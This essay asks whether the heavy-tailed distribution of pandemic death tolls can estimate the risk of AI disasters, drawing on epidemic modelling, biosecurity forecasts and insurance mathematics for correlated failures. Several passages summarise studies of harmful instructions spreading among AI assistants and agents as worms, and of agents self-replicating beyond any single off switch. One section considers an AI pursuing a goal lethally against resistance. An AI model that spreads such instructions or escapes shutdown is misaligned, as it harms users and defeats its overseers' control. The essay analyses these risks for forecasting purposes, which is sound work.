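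Sometimes an earlier outbreak makes a later one milder. The H1N1 influenza that appeared in 1977 mostly affected people under about 25, because many older people had been exposed to similar viruses before H1N1 disappeared in 1957.

Counts of epidemics over time are weaker evidence of dependence, because the rate can vary without one epidemic influencing another and some of the variation comes from gaps in the records. Marani and colleagues found that the yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold and rose and fell in sustained patterns, with up to twelve in one year. They acknowledge that changes in monitoring and reporting contribute to this variation, mostly in the early part of their record. Corral attributes the uneven rate in Cirillo and Taleb's data mainly to missing epidemics, and names ten in Spain alone that each killed more than 10,000 people.

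Even a real change in the rate of epidemics does not necessarily change the tail index, α. Marani and colleagues let the number of epidemics vary but kept one severity distribution for the whole period, because the intensities of very different diseases fitted a single curve. In their model, tripling the rate at which diseases emerge roughly triples the yearly probability of an extreme epidemic and leaves α unchanged. Corral also found little change in α when he refitted the power law to the 50 epidemics that began between 1485 and 2000, a period with a steadier rate of about one per decade. It fell from 0.344 to 0.325.

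### How clustering affects the estimate

Statisticians measure the clustering of extreme events with the extremal index, written Θ. It is 1 divided by the average number of extreme events in a cluster, so it equals 1 when extremes occur singly and 0.5 when they come in pairs on average. The formal definition, which *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) credits to Leadbetter, concerns the largest event. Write F(x) for the probability that a single event stays below x. The largest of n independent events then stays below x with probability F(x)^n. With clustering, this probability becomes approximately

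F(x)^(nΘ)

For the purpose of predicting the largest event, n clustered events are therefore worth only about nΘ independent ones.

Clustering does not normally change the tail index, but it does change the error bars. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (Köhler, Heckens and Guhr, 2026) explains that the tail has the same shape as it would for independent events if events far apart in time are nearly independent and the process that generates them stays the same over time. *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (Drees, 2007) explains that the usual estimators still work on dependent data, but a margin of error calculated as if the data were independent will normally be too narrow.

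If the 25 epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's fit came in pairs, and the second epidemic in each pair added no new information about severity, the effective sample would be 12 or 13. The standard error of the shape parameter ξ would rise from 0.52 to about 0.74. The rough 95% range for α would widen from 0.4–1.7 to about 0.3 to more than 5, and at the upper end pandemics would hardly be heavy-tailed.

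The loss of precision can be larger. Drees gives a formula for a series in which each value is a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus an independent shock. Dependence multiplies the variance of the Hill estimate of ξ by

(1 + |φ|^α)/(1 − |φ|^α)

If φ is 0.5 and α is 0.62, the variance is almost five times as large and the standard error more than doubles. Epidemics surely don't follow such a simple rule. If a war causes three epidemics whose sizes are unrelated, the sample loses no information, because each toll is still a separate measurement of severity. Links between epidemics matter for α if large tolls tend to accompany other large tolls, as they did in Mexico.

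Cirillo and Taleb's robustness tests can't detect this problem, because their random changes and removals leave most clusters in place.

One possible remedy is to keep only the largest event in each cluster. Drees considers this most suitable for short and clearly separate clusters, such as storms in wave-height data from the Dutch coast. Epidemics that share a war or a conquest have no such clear boundaries. In *Improved estimation for temporally clustered extremes*, Fawcett and Walshaw also found in simulations that keeping only the largest events could seriously bias estimates. They recommend using every extreme event and widening the error bars instead.

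That seems the better approach for pandemics, though it's hard to say how much wider the error bars should be. Analysts commonly estimate Θ by dividing the number of clusters by the number of extreme events, but *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) notes that Θ is hard even to define when the underlying process changes over time. Trade, medicine and population have all changed enormously over the 2,500 years the pandemic record covers.

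Clustering also makes quiet periods less reassuring. Suppose an average of two epidemics per century pass some threshold. If they occur independently, about 14% of centuries will have none, compared with about 37% if they always arrive in pairs.

### Epidemics with human causes

In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, which had no recorded history of the disease. United Nations peacekeepers had arrived on 8 October from Nepal, where cholera was spreading in Kathmandu. Orata and colleagues date the first case to 12 October, near the peacekeepers' camp. According to an account cited in *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2016), a contractor emptied the camp's waste tanks on 16 or 17 October, found the septic pit full and dumped the sewage, much of which ran into a stream. By the next morning many people downstream were ill.

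The genetic evidence is strong. Researchers who compared bacteria from Haiti and Nepal found only one or two differences in the core genome. By May 2016 the UN had recorded 9,145 deaths. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to the people of Haiti that December (UN News, *UN’s Ban apologizes to people of Haiti*, 2016).

The UN's own expert panel accepted that human activity had contaminated the river, but added that sewage could not have produced such an outbreak without poor sanitation and weak health care. Alston criticises the panel for then concluding that nobody was at fault. The outbreak seems to me to have had both causes, since peacekeepers brought the pathogen and conditions in Haiti helped determine how many people it killed.

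The origin of the 1977 influenza is less certain. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, although 27 years of circulation in people should have changed it considerably. Many samples were also sensitive to temperature, which Dhawan and colleagues describe as a sign of work on weakened live vaccines. They consider an accidental release established. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* favours either a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial.

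Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that a laboratory was responsible, and *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* describes the theory as unconfirmed. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* argues against it on the grounds that the institution responsible would have admitted it by now. This argument is weak because it took thirteen years for a Russian leader to admit that anthrax had escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979. The stored-virus explanation fits the evidence best, but nobody has identified the laboratory or the trial.

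Accidents of this kind are fairly common. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. Pandemics are therefore not purely natural events, so having a human cause does not by itself set AI disasters apart from them.

A human cause mainly affects how often epidemics start. Once cholera is in a river, it spreads the same way whether a peacekeeper or a merchant carried it there, so an accidental origin isn't in itself a reason to expect a different tail index. But the record offers little direct evidence on this. Cirillo and Taleb put Haiti's toll at 10,000, far below their threshold, and their table omits the 1977 influenza. We can therefore learn almost nothing from their tail index of 0.62 about epidemics that began with a laboratory or sanitation failure.

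Deliberate release could affect the severity of pandemics as well as their frequency, because an attacker could choose a pathogen for its ability to spread and release it in several cities at once. If AI helped to design the pathogen, it would also be hard to decide whether the deaths were AI-caused. A commenter asked the creator of the ten-million-death Manifold question whether a pandemic that began with a laboratory's AI-designed bioweapon would count. The creator had not decided, and proposed to weigh any human blunder and the laboratory's safety record against how much the AI's work accounted for the pathogen's infectiousness and virulence.

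## What makes a pandemic large, and could AI harm grow in the same way?

The simplest mathematical description of how infections multiply is the branching process. Each infected person infects a random number of others, each of them does the same, and the outbreak ends when nobody infects anyone new. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that one infected person infects. The argument for applying the pandemic tail index (α) to AI depends on whether AI harms grow in a similar way.

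### How contagion produces a power law

When R is below 1, outbreaks tend to shrink from one generation to the next and stay small. At R = 0.9, the average outbreak infects ten people. When R is above 1, an outbreak can still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until it runs short of people to infect or countermeasures stop it. The table shows the probability that an outbreak starting from one case reaches a given size. It assumes that people infect others at a constant rate until they recover, and that the population is unlimited.

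| R | 100 cases | 10,000 cases | 1 million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 51 | practically never | practically never |
| 0.99 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 500 | practically never |
| 1 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 177 | 1 in 1,770 |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

At R = 1, a hundredfold larger outbreak is ten times less likely, which is a power law with α = 1/2. To see why, imagine going through the infected people one at a time while keeping a count of those still to examine. Each examination takes one person off the count and adds everyone that person infected. At R = 1 the additions and removals balance on average, so the count wanders up and down without a trend. The outbreak is over when the count reaches zero, and the number of steps taken by then is the total number of people infected. A trendless random walk that starts just above zero stays above it for n steps with a probability proportional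 to 1/√n. If σ² is the variance in how many people one case infects, the probability that an outbreak exceeds a large size n is about

√(2/(πσ²n))

*Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (2012) shows that the exponent is the same for any critical branching process with a single type of case and a finite variance. The paper gives the exponent as 3/2 because it uses the probability density, whose exponent is α + 1. Real populations are finite, but *An infection process near criticality* (2020) explains that the standard epidemic model reduces to a branching process when the population is very large.

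However, when R is slightly below 1, the power law holds only up to about 4/(1 − R)² cases. That limit is 400 cases at R = 0.9 and 40,000 at R = 0.99, and it reaches the millions only if R is within about 0.001 of 1. Nothing about viruses or bacteria brings R that close to 1, so something else would have to.

### Why R might settle near 1

Corral, who doubts that the death tolls alone prove a power law, suggests that public response could bring R close to 1. An epidemic must start with R above 1 to become large. As deaths mount, people and governments act, which lowers R. If R ends up near 1, the branching process predicts a power-law tail with an α of 1/2.

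A fully successful response would push R well below 1 and end the epidemic, so the argument also needs a reason why the response stops short. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R=1)* (Manrubia and Zanette, 2021) offers one that doesn't depend on governments. In the paper's model, people adjust how much risk they take as the threat of infection changes, and successive waves bring R to 1. If people relax when cases fall, R drifts back up.

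An α of 1/2 is consistent with the pandemic record, but so are many other values. Corral calls his argument highly idealised. For example, it assumes that every disease kills the same fraction of the people it infects. That assumption probably matters little. Because a fatality rate can't exceed 100%, differences between diseases don't change α at the far end of the tail if fatality rates are unrelated to the number of infections.

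At R = 1, superspreading, in which a few people cause most of the infections, makes very large outbreaks rarer. If a few cases infect many people, most cases infect nobody, so most outbreaks end almost at once. Multiplying the variance σ² by ten makes any given large size about a third as likely, but α stays at 1/2. As Corral notes, α rises only when superspreading is so extreme that the variance is infinite. If the probability that one case infects more than k people falls as k^−a, with a between 1 and 2, then α = 1/a. *Finite-time scaling for epidemic processes with power-law superspreading events* (2021) likewise reports that all processes with a finite variance share one pattern, which those with an infinite variance don't follow.

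Contagion can also produce a power law when R is well above 1, provided that the moment of control is partly a matter of luck. Suppose that cases double every d days and that half of the epidemics still growing come under control every h days. The probability of reaching size x is then proportional to x^(−d/h), so

α = d/h

An α of 0.62 would mean that half of all epidemics come under control within about 1.6 doubling times. Real epidemics are much less regular, but the formula is still useful for thinking about AI because it makes the tail index a ratio between the speed of spread and the speed of response, and software could change both.

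### Epidemics that AI helps to start

AI could cause mass death in at least four ways. It could help someone make a pathogen, a failure could spread from system to system, a shared fault could affect every deployment at once, or an AI could pursue a goal in a way that kills people. The case for using the pandemic index is strongest when AI helps make a pathogen, because contagion would still determine the death toll.

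*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model to help enhance pathogens or toxins. Researchers have also used AI to produce novel viruses, according to *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026).

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk from individuals and very small groups. The report estimates the death toll starting from the severity of natural pandemics, and counts an attack as an epidemic if it kills at least 10,000 people. These are its central estimates, before any new safeguards. They come from simulations, so the columns don't multiply exactly.

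| AI capability | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% | 2.5 million | 2,000 |
| Coaching in laboratory work and planning | 1.05% | 2.5 million | 14,000 |
| Coaching plus discovery of new viruses | 1.3% | 10 million | 52,000 |

Coaching affects only the frequency of epidemics. More people could carry out an attack, but they would use known pathogens, so the tail index from natural pandemics could still apply. Discovery of new viruses also changes the severity, and Righetti's 90% range for the death toll widens from 0.1–10 million to 0.1–100 million. Because only the top of the range rises, the tail becomes heavier, and an index from natural pandemics would understate the chance of the worst outcomes.

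The main objection is that people would have selected the pathogen, and it isn't clear whether that would make the largest death tolls more or less likely. Righetti points out that attackers might choose the pathogen that is easiest to make over the most severe one, but also that a deliberate attempt makes the mildest outcomes less likely. Forecasters Righetti surveyed, especially the subject-matter experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data of Marani and colleagues imply. The average death toll depends heavily on epidemics of that size. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but only 0.4 million to 1.1 million when epidemics that kill over 100 million are excluded.

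AI could also speed up the response. The World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026) states that AI is cutting the time needed for genetic sequencing and pathogen surveillance from weeks to hours, and that natural hazards remain more likely than man-made ones. In the formula α = d/h, faster control makes h smaller and the tail thinner, while a pathogen chosen for rapid spread makes d smaller and the tail heavier. We can't tell from natural pandemics which effect would be larger.

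Most recent forecasts concern how often such epidemics will occur. The largest survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), covered 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The forecast rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025.

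The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

A laboratory trial later found less benefit from AI than most forecasters had expected. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 4 of 77 novices with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. Their median predictions were success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. After the forecasters learned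 the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

That trial tested models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. It also had too few successes to rule out that AI had doubled the success rate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks done at a computer from about 5% to over 17%.

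### Failures that copy themselves

A harmful instruction or program that spreads between AI systems also has a reproduction number, so a branching process can describe its early growth. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 30 AI assistants whose users exchanged files. Each assistant infected early on passed the harmful instructions to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. Superspreading also occurred, with 53% of infected assistants infecting no others and the most prolific 20% causing 69% of transmissions. *AgentWorm* (2026) modelled spread between AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and calculated reproduction numbers from 2.0 to 4.2.

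The attacks do resemble epidemics, but neither study shows the process that would produce a power law. In the simulations, the instructions reached 60–100% of assistants, depending on the model, and R fell below 1 because there were few left to infect. *AgentWorm* assumes that operators reset a fixed share of infected agents in each cycle, however far the attack has spread, so it leaves out the growing public response that Corral's argument relies on. Under this assumption, infection levels off at about 95% of agents even for the most resistant model. Groups of 30 are also far too small to show a heavy tail.

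Growth in *Share-Borne AI Virus* was roughly linear, at about one new assistant every two time steps, because the infection spread only when someone opened an infected file. Linear growth weakens the case for a heavy tail. If an outbreak grows by a constant amount per day and has a constant daily chance of being stopped, the probability of it reaching a given size falls by the same factor with each additional thousand systems. Outbreak sizes then follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail.

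Other programs could spread much faster, and then α = d/h could take almost any value. If an attack doubles every hour and defenders stop half of these attacks within a day, α is about 0.04, so most attacks that get going would reach nearly every vulnerable system. If defenders stop half within half an hour, α is 2. The speeds of attack and defense are both unrelated to the doubling time of a disease.

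A software outbreak can also end more abruptly than a disease outbreak, because a company that hosts a model can switch it off for everyone. That takes R to zero without any period near 1. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that agents replicating outside their original infrastructure would have no single off switch. In the experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), individual attacks often failed, but copies of the worm kept returning to difficult targets until one succeeded. A disease model that treats some people as immune would underestimate this kind of spread.

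Finally, the death toll depends on which systems are infected as well as how many, because a compromised hospital system could kill many patients while a compromised note-taking assistant may harm nobody. Even if the number of infected systems followed a power law with the pandemic α, deaths could have a different α if a few systems control far more lives than the rest. The epidemic model is therefore a reasonable starting point for failures that copy themselves, but its parameters have to be estimated from data on software.

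### Faults that strike everywhere at once

When a faulty update reaches every deployment of an AI system at once, R is zero and the number of deployments with the fault is fixed from the start. The death toll depends on how many people those deployments affect, what share of them die, and how soon someone notices. If most of the deaths happen within minutes, people have no time to become more cautious as the toll rises, so Corral's explanation for the pandemic tail does not apply.

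A slow-acting fault, such as a medical model recommending slightly wrong doses, could kill patients for months before anyone noticed the pattern. But the deaths would accumulate at a steady rate instead of doubling. If the chance of detection were the same each week, the distribution of total deaths would again have a thin tail.

Death tolls from shared faults could still have a heavy tail for a different reason. A few AI models may have vastly more users than the rest. If the number of deployments per model follows a power law and a fault is equally likely in any model, death tolls could have the same tail index. That index would reflect market size, though, so data on AI use would be a far better source for it than the history of plague.

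The pandemic index applies only weakly here, which matters because many forecasters expect AI disasters of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about AI-driven events that cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. The causes participants named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. They named deliberate use of AI as a weapon by humans less often, at a level similar to transport accidents.

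### An AI that pursues a goal

In a branching process, an outbreak stops when chance or countermeasures break every chain of infection, but an AI that pursues a goal may find another way to continue. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild version of this problem. Models that work for long periods can solve hard, open-ended tasks, but their persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access to the model after seeing failures during limited internal use that its earlier tests had missed.

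If an AI took deadly action on a large scale, the death toll would depend largely on its goal and its ability to overcome resistance. Some attempts would fail early and kill few people or none. An attempt that got past the main defences might continue until the AI had achieved its goal, which could require a limited number of deaths or, in the worst case, killing nearly everyone. Most tolls could therefore be either small or enormous, with few in between, and no single α describes such a distribution.

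Pathogens adapt too. New variants escape immunity, and efforts to stop transmission favour strains that spread more easily. But evolution doesn't involve planning, so a virus doesn't prepare for a countermeasure that nobody has used yet. Wars provide a stronger objection because they involve planning, goals and opponents who adapt, yet Cirillo and Taleb class war deaths among the few phenomena as prone to extremes as pandemic deaths. Purposeful action therefore doesn't rule out a power law. However, this is a reason to consider a power-law index estimated from wars, and wars usually end when one side gives up or both are exhausted, which may not be true of a conflict with an AI.

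The same expert survey is hard to reconcile with a single power law. If events arrive independently, a 62% chance of at least one by 2050 means about one expected event. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, is 16 million times as deadly as an event with 50 deaths. With an α of 0.62, only one event in about 29,000 would be that large, so the chance of one by 2050 would be about 0.003%. The median expert's forecast for an AI catastrophe of that size was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, which is 300 to 1,500 times as high.

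The comparison is rough, partly because the smaller event can qualify through damage alone. Counting only deaths would lower the 62% and widen the gap. The experts may be wrong, since nobody has a track record of predicting catastrophes of this kind. But their answers make sense if they expect the largest disasters to come from a different process, such as a loss of control, rather than from ordinary accidents that grow.

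### Perrier's threshold model

In Perrier's model, heavy tails can arise without contagion. The model has a control parameter, which could represent an AI system's computing resources, its autonomy or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. This parameter varies at random and has some chance of crossing a threshold. The system stays in a safe state and causes no loss until that happens. It then moves to a new state, x, and the loss grows with x, for example as x^p.

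How the loss behaves just above the threshold determines the tail. Write s for the distance by which the parameter exceeds the threshold. Suppose first that x is proportional to s^−m, so the loss becomes infinite as the parameter approaches the threshold from above. A loss greater than y then requires s to be smaller than a distance proportional to y^(−1/(mp)). If the parameter has a roughly constant chance of landing at any point near the threshold, the loss follows a power law with

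α = 1/(mp)

This would be a real explanation for a heavy tail, because ordinary randomness in the parameter produces extreme losses.

Perrier's theorem assumes an infinite loss at the threshold, but in the worked example x grows as the square root of s, so the loss is small just past the threshold and becomes large only when the parameter goes far beyond it. There isn't really a jump either, because the new state grows smoothly from zero. The tail of the loss then depends on the tail of the parameter. If the parameter follows a power law with index k, the loss has an α of k/(mp), which is 2k when the loss is proportional to x, but if the parameter has a bell-shaped distribution, the loss has no power-law tail.

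Perrier calls the model a toy and acknowledges that different distributions of the parameter lead to different tails. To get an index from the model, researchers would have to identify a measurable parameter in real AI systems, find its threshold and show how harm changes beyond it.

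## What does correlation across deployments do to the tail?

Correlation between deployments can make a very large AI disaster far more likely without changing the average number of deaths. It does not by itself produce a power law. If a single deployment could cause a catastrophe alone, correlation can make the largest death tolls rarer. The effect depends on how many people one deployment can kill and on what the deployments have in common.

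Two deployments are correlated when the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely. If each fails with probability p in a given year, the correlation between their failures is

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²)/(p(1 − p))

If two deployments each have a small probability p of failing, and their failures have correlation ρ, learning that one has failed raises the probability that the other has too from p to about p + ρ. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, it rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, so even this small correlation makes the second failure eleven times as likely.

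### Sites that can each kill only a few people

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use the same AI system and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a failure that kills ten patients. The average is then one failure and ten deaths a year. If the failures are independent, 100 deaths in a year would require ten of them, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 10 million.

Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a common cause, such as a faulty update, that hits every hospital at once. Each hospital has a yearly chance of 0.0009 of failing on its own and 0.0001 of failing through the common cause, so its total risk is unchanged. The average toll is also unchanged, at ten deaths a year. Nine come from hospitals failing on their own, and one comes from the common cause, which kills 10,000 people about once in 10,000 years. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model, where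 β is the share of failures that come from the common cause. Here β is 0.1, and the correlation between any two hospitals is also about 0.1.

| Deaths per year | Independent hospitals | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of 10,000 | practically zero | 1 in 10,000 |

Neither column follows a power law. With independent hospitals, the probability falls by a larger factor with each additional failure. It falls by a factor of 2.4 between at least one failure and at least two, and by a factor of ten between at least nine and at least ten. With the common cause, the probability of at least 10,000 deaths is almost the same as the probability of at least 100, and the probability of more than 10,000 is zero. Under a power law with an α of 0.62, the probability would fall by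 a factor of 17 between 100 and 10,000 deaths. Estimating α from the common-cause curve would give roughly zero up to 10,000 deaths and infinity beyond.

Insurers normally deal with uncertain losses by covering many customers, so that the average loss per customer becomes predictable. A common cause prevents this. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for insurers of AI agents who face failures from a shared model update. Write q for the probability of such a failure, m₁ for the average loss per deployment when it happens and m₀ for the average loss when it doesn't. As the number of deployments grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

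q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

In the hospital example, q is 0.0001, m₁ is ten deaths and m₀ is 0.009. The standard deviation of the average toll per hospital levels off at about 0.1 deaths, ten times the mean, however many hospitals join. If the hospitals were independent, it would keep falling, to 0.01 for 1,000 hospitals and 0.0003 for a million. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need a separate arrangement for systemic losses, such as limits on payouts, reinsurance or a public backstop.

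Even if we knew the correlation exactly, we could not work out the tail from it. A common cause might hit only some of the hospitals, chosen at random each time. The table shows three versions of the example, all with an average toll of ten deaths a year and a correlation of about 0.1 between any two hospitals.

| Hospitals hit | Yearly chance of the common cause | Typical toll | Share of failures it causes |
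|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Half | 1 in 2,500 | 5,000 | 20% |
| A tenth | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100% |

The death toll of a disaster depends on how many hospitals fail together, which the correlation ρ between pairs of hospitals does not determine. A regulator who knew only that ρ was 0.1 could not tell whether to prepare for 1,000 deaths once every 100 years or 10,000 deaths once every 10,000 years.

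### Faults that reach a random number of sites

A real fault may affect only the sites that installed a certain version, use a certain feature or face a certain kind of input. Let K be the number of sites that a fault reaches, and suppose that K follows a power law with tail index γ. If each affected site has μ deaths on average and no site can have very many, then for large x

P(total deaths > x) ≈ P(K > x/μ)

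Total deaths therefore have the same tail index as the number of sites, K. Robert and Segers prove this in *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*, under conditions that are fairly easy to meet. The deaths at different sites must be independent draws from one distribution, and deaths per site, raised to some power above 1, must have a finite average. If K doesn't depend on how deadly the fault is at each site, these conditions are enough when K has an infinite mean. When K has a finite mean, deaths per site must also have a lighter tail than K. If K and the deaths at each site may depend on each other, the tail of deaths per site must be lighter than K's by more than one unit of the index. All of these tail conditions hold if deaths per site have an upper limit, as they do at a hospital, which can't lose more patients than it has.

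Suppose γ is 0.8, the power law starts at one site, and an affected site has ten deaths on average. A fault kills more than 100,000 people if it reaches more than 10,000 sites, and about one fault in 1,600 does. If the average were 100 deaths per site, the fault would have to reach only 1,000 sites, and about one in 250 would. Raising the average number of deaths per site makes every large toll more likely by the same factor, but the tail index is still 0.8.

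Robert and Segers apply their theorem to earthquake insurance. No claim can exceed the value of the property, but an earthquake strong enough to destroy one house will probably destroy hundreds nearby. The energy of earthquakes follows a power law with an index close to 1, so the number of claims and the total payout do too. Geology determines this index, while the houses affect only the scale. For AI faults of this kind, γ would depend on how software spreads through hospitals, power grids and other services, and estimating it would take data on installations and updates.

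If γ comes from differences in the popularity of AI models, it equals the index for deployments per model only when a fault is as likely in an obscure model as in a popular one. If every deployment adds a chance of triggering a fault, or if attackers prefer popular targets, faults will be more common in widely used models. When the number of faults in a model is proportional to its deployments, γ is exactly 1 lower than the index for deployments per model, so an index of 1.5 for deployments becomes 0.5 for the reach of faults. Heavier testing of popular models would tend to raise γ.

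A power law in K can also arise without any very popular model. Imagine a fault that spreads from one site to the next and has a fixed chance of being caught at each. The number of sites it reaches then has a thin tail. But some faults are much harder to spot than others, so the chance of being caught varies. Robert and Segers work through the same mathematics for insurance customers who differ in ways the insurer can't see. In their example, the probability of at least n claims is

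(c/(c + n))^γ

where c sets the scale. This is a power law even though the number of claims from any one type of customer has a thin tail. Applied to AI, γ would measure how common the nearly undetectable faults are. A company can reduce K for faults that show themselves quickly by releasing each update to a few sites first, but this does little against a fault that takes months to appear.

The assumption most likely to fail is that deaths at different sites are independent. The fault determines how dangerous the errors are, so one fault might kill a single patient at each hospital and another might kill fifty. The total is then roughly the number of affected sites, K, multiplied by the deaths per site. If both follow power laws and are independent of each other, the total follows a power law with the smaller of the two indexes. Whatever the index, the power law has to stop once a fault has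 reached every site.

### Sites that could each cause a catastrophe

Some deployments could do almost unlimited harm on their own. For example, an AI system in a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens could start an epidemic. Suppose there are N such sites and the death toll at each follows a power law with index α. Correlation between sites leaves α unchanged but changes the probability of any given very large toll.

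If the sites are independent, a very large total nearly always comes from a disaster at one of them. With N sites, the probability that the total exceeds x is therefore about N times the probability that a single site's toll exceeds x. If the sites are fully dependent, they all have the same toll, so the total exceeds x when each site's toll exceeds x/N. Under a power law, this is N^α times as likely as a toll above x at one site. The table gives these multipliers for 1,000 sites.

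| | α = 0.62 | α = 1 | α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sites | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fully dependent sites | 72 | 1,000 | 63,000 |

Correlation across deployments makes very large totals 63 times as likely when the tail exponent α is 1.6, but only about one-fourteenth as likely when α is 0.62. The effect changes direction at α = 1, which is also where the mean becomes infinite.

To see why, consider a total of a million deaths across 1,000 sites. If the sites are independent, a disaster at one of them has to kill a million people, and there are a thousand chances of that. If they are fully dependent, the disaster has to kill only 1,000 people at each site, but it happens at every site at once, so there is only one chance of it. When α is 0.62, a toll of 1,000 at a site is only 72 times as likely as a toll of a million, so a million deaths in total is more likely if the sites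 are independent. When α is 1.6, the smaller toll is 63,000 times as likely, so a million deaths is more likely if the sites are fully dependent.

The result also holds for single events. The yearly rate of events with at least x deaths is λ × (x/u)^−α. If the N sites are independent, each produces its own events, which multiplies the frequency λ by N. If they are fully dependent, every event is N times as deadly, which multiplies the threshold u by N instead.

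Financial researchers studied this problem before anyone applied it to AI. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, warned about correlation and infinite means in the losses that banks suffer from internal failures. Insurers usually prefer small shares of many independent risks to one whole risk. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that for power-law losses with an α of 1 or less, the shares are worse because they are more likely to exceed any given loss, whether moderate or extreme. Sharing makes losses smaller but more frequent, and the higher frequency has the larger effect. Holding one whole risk is mathematically the same as holding equal shares of many risks that always have identical losses, so the theorem also compares independent sites with fully dependent ones.

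Chen and colleagues also cover losses that occur only after a rare trigger, which may be the same for every risk or different for each. Failures can therefore be correlated in timing but not in size, as when a faulty update makes all 1,000 sites fail on the same day but local conditions determine how many people die at each. Very large totals are then just as likely as if the sites had failed on separate days, because the size of the disaster still varies independently between sites. The multiplier falls from N to N^α only if the disaster is also the same size at every site. A shared trigger does change how likely smaller totals are, since any failure now involves all 1,000 sites.

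Full dependence is an extreme assumption, but a weaker link gives similar results. Miao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*, study losses that are each the product of a common shock and a local factor. For AI, the shock could represent how dangerous a fault is, and the local factor how exposed a site is. If the local factors follow an exponential distribution, as in one of their models, the multipliers for 1,000 sites are about 81 at an α of 0.62 and 44,000 at 1.6, close to the 72 and 63,000 for full dependence. In their simulations of 100 losses with an α of 0.8, large totals were more likely under independence at every level they plotted.

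Other kinds of dependence lead to the same reversal. Chen and Wang (2024) report in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that, for a widely used family of dependence models, stronger dependence shrinks the tail of the total when the mean is infinite and enlarges it when the mean is finite. Barbe, Fougères and Genest extend the underlying formulas to a broader class in *On the Tail Behavior of Sums of Dependent Risks*. But moderate losses can be exceptions. Miao and colleagues construct two losses that are always either both in the lowest 80% of outcomes or both in the highest 20%, and are otherwise independent. For this pair, sharing the risks makes some levels of loss more likely and others less likely.

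### How a cap on deaths limits the reversal

Correlated AI systems are not necessarily safer, even if their harms have the pandemic α of 0.62. Correlation can reduce the risk only if a single site can produce the whole toll, and most sites can't.

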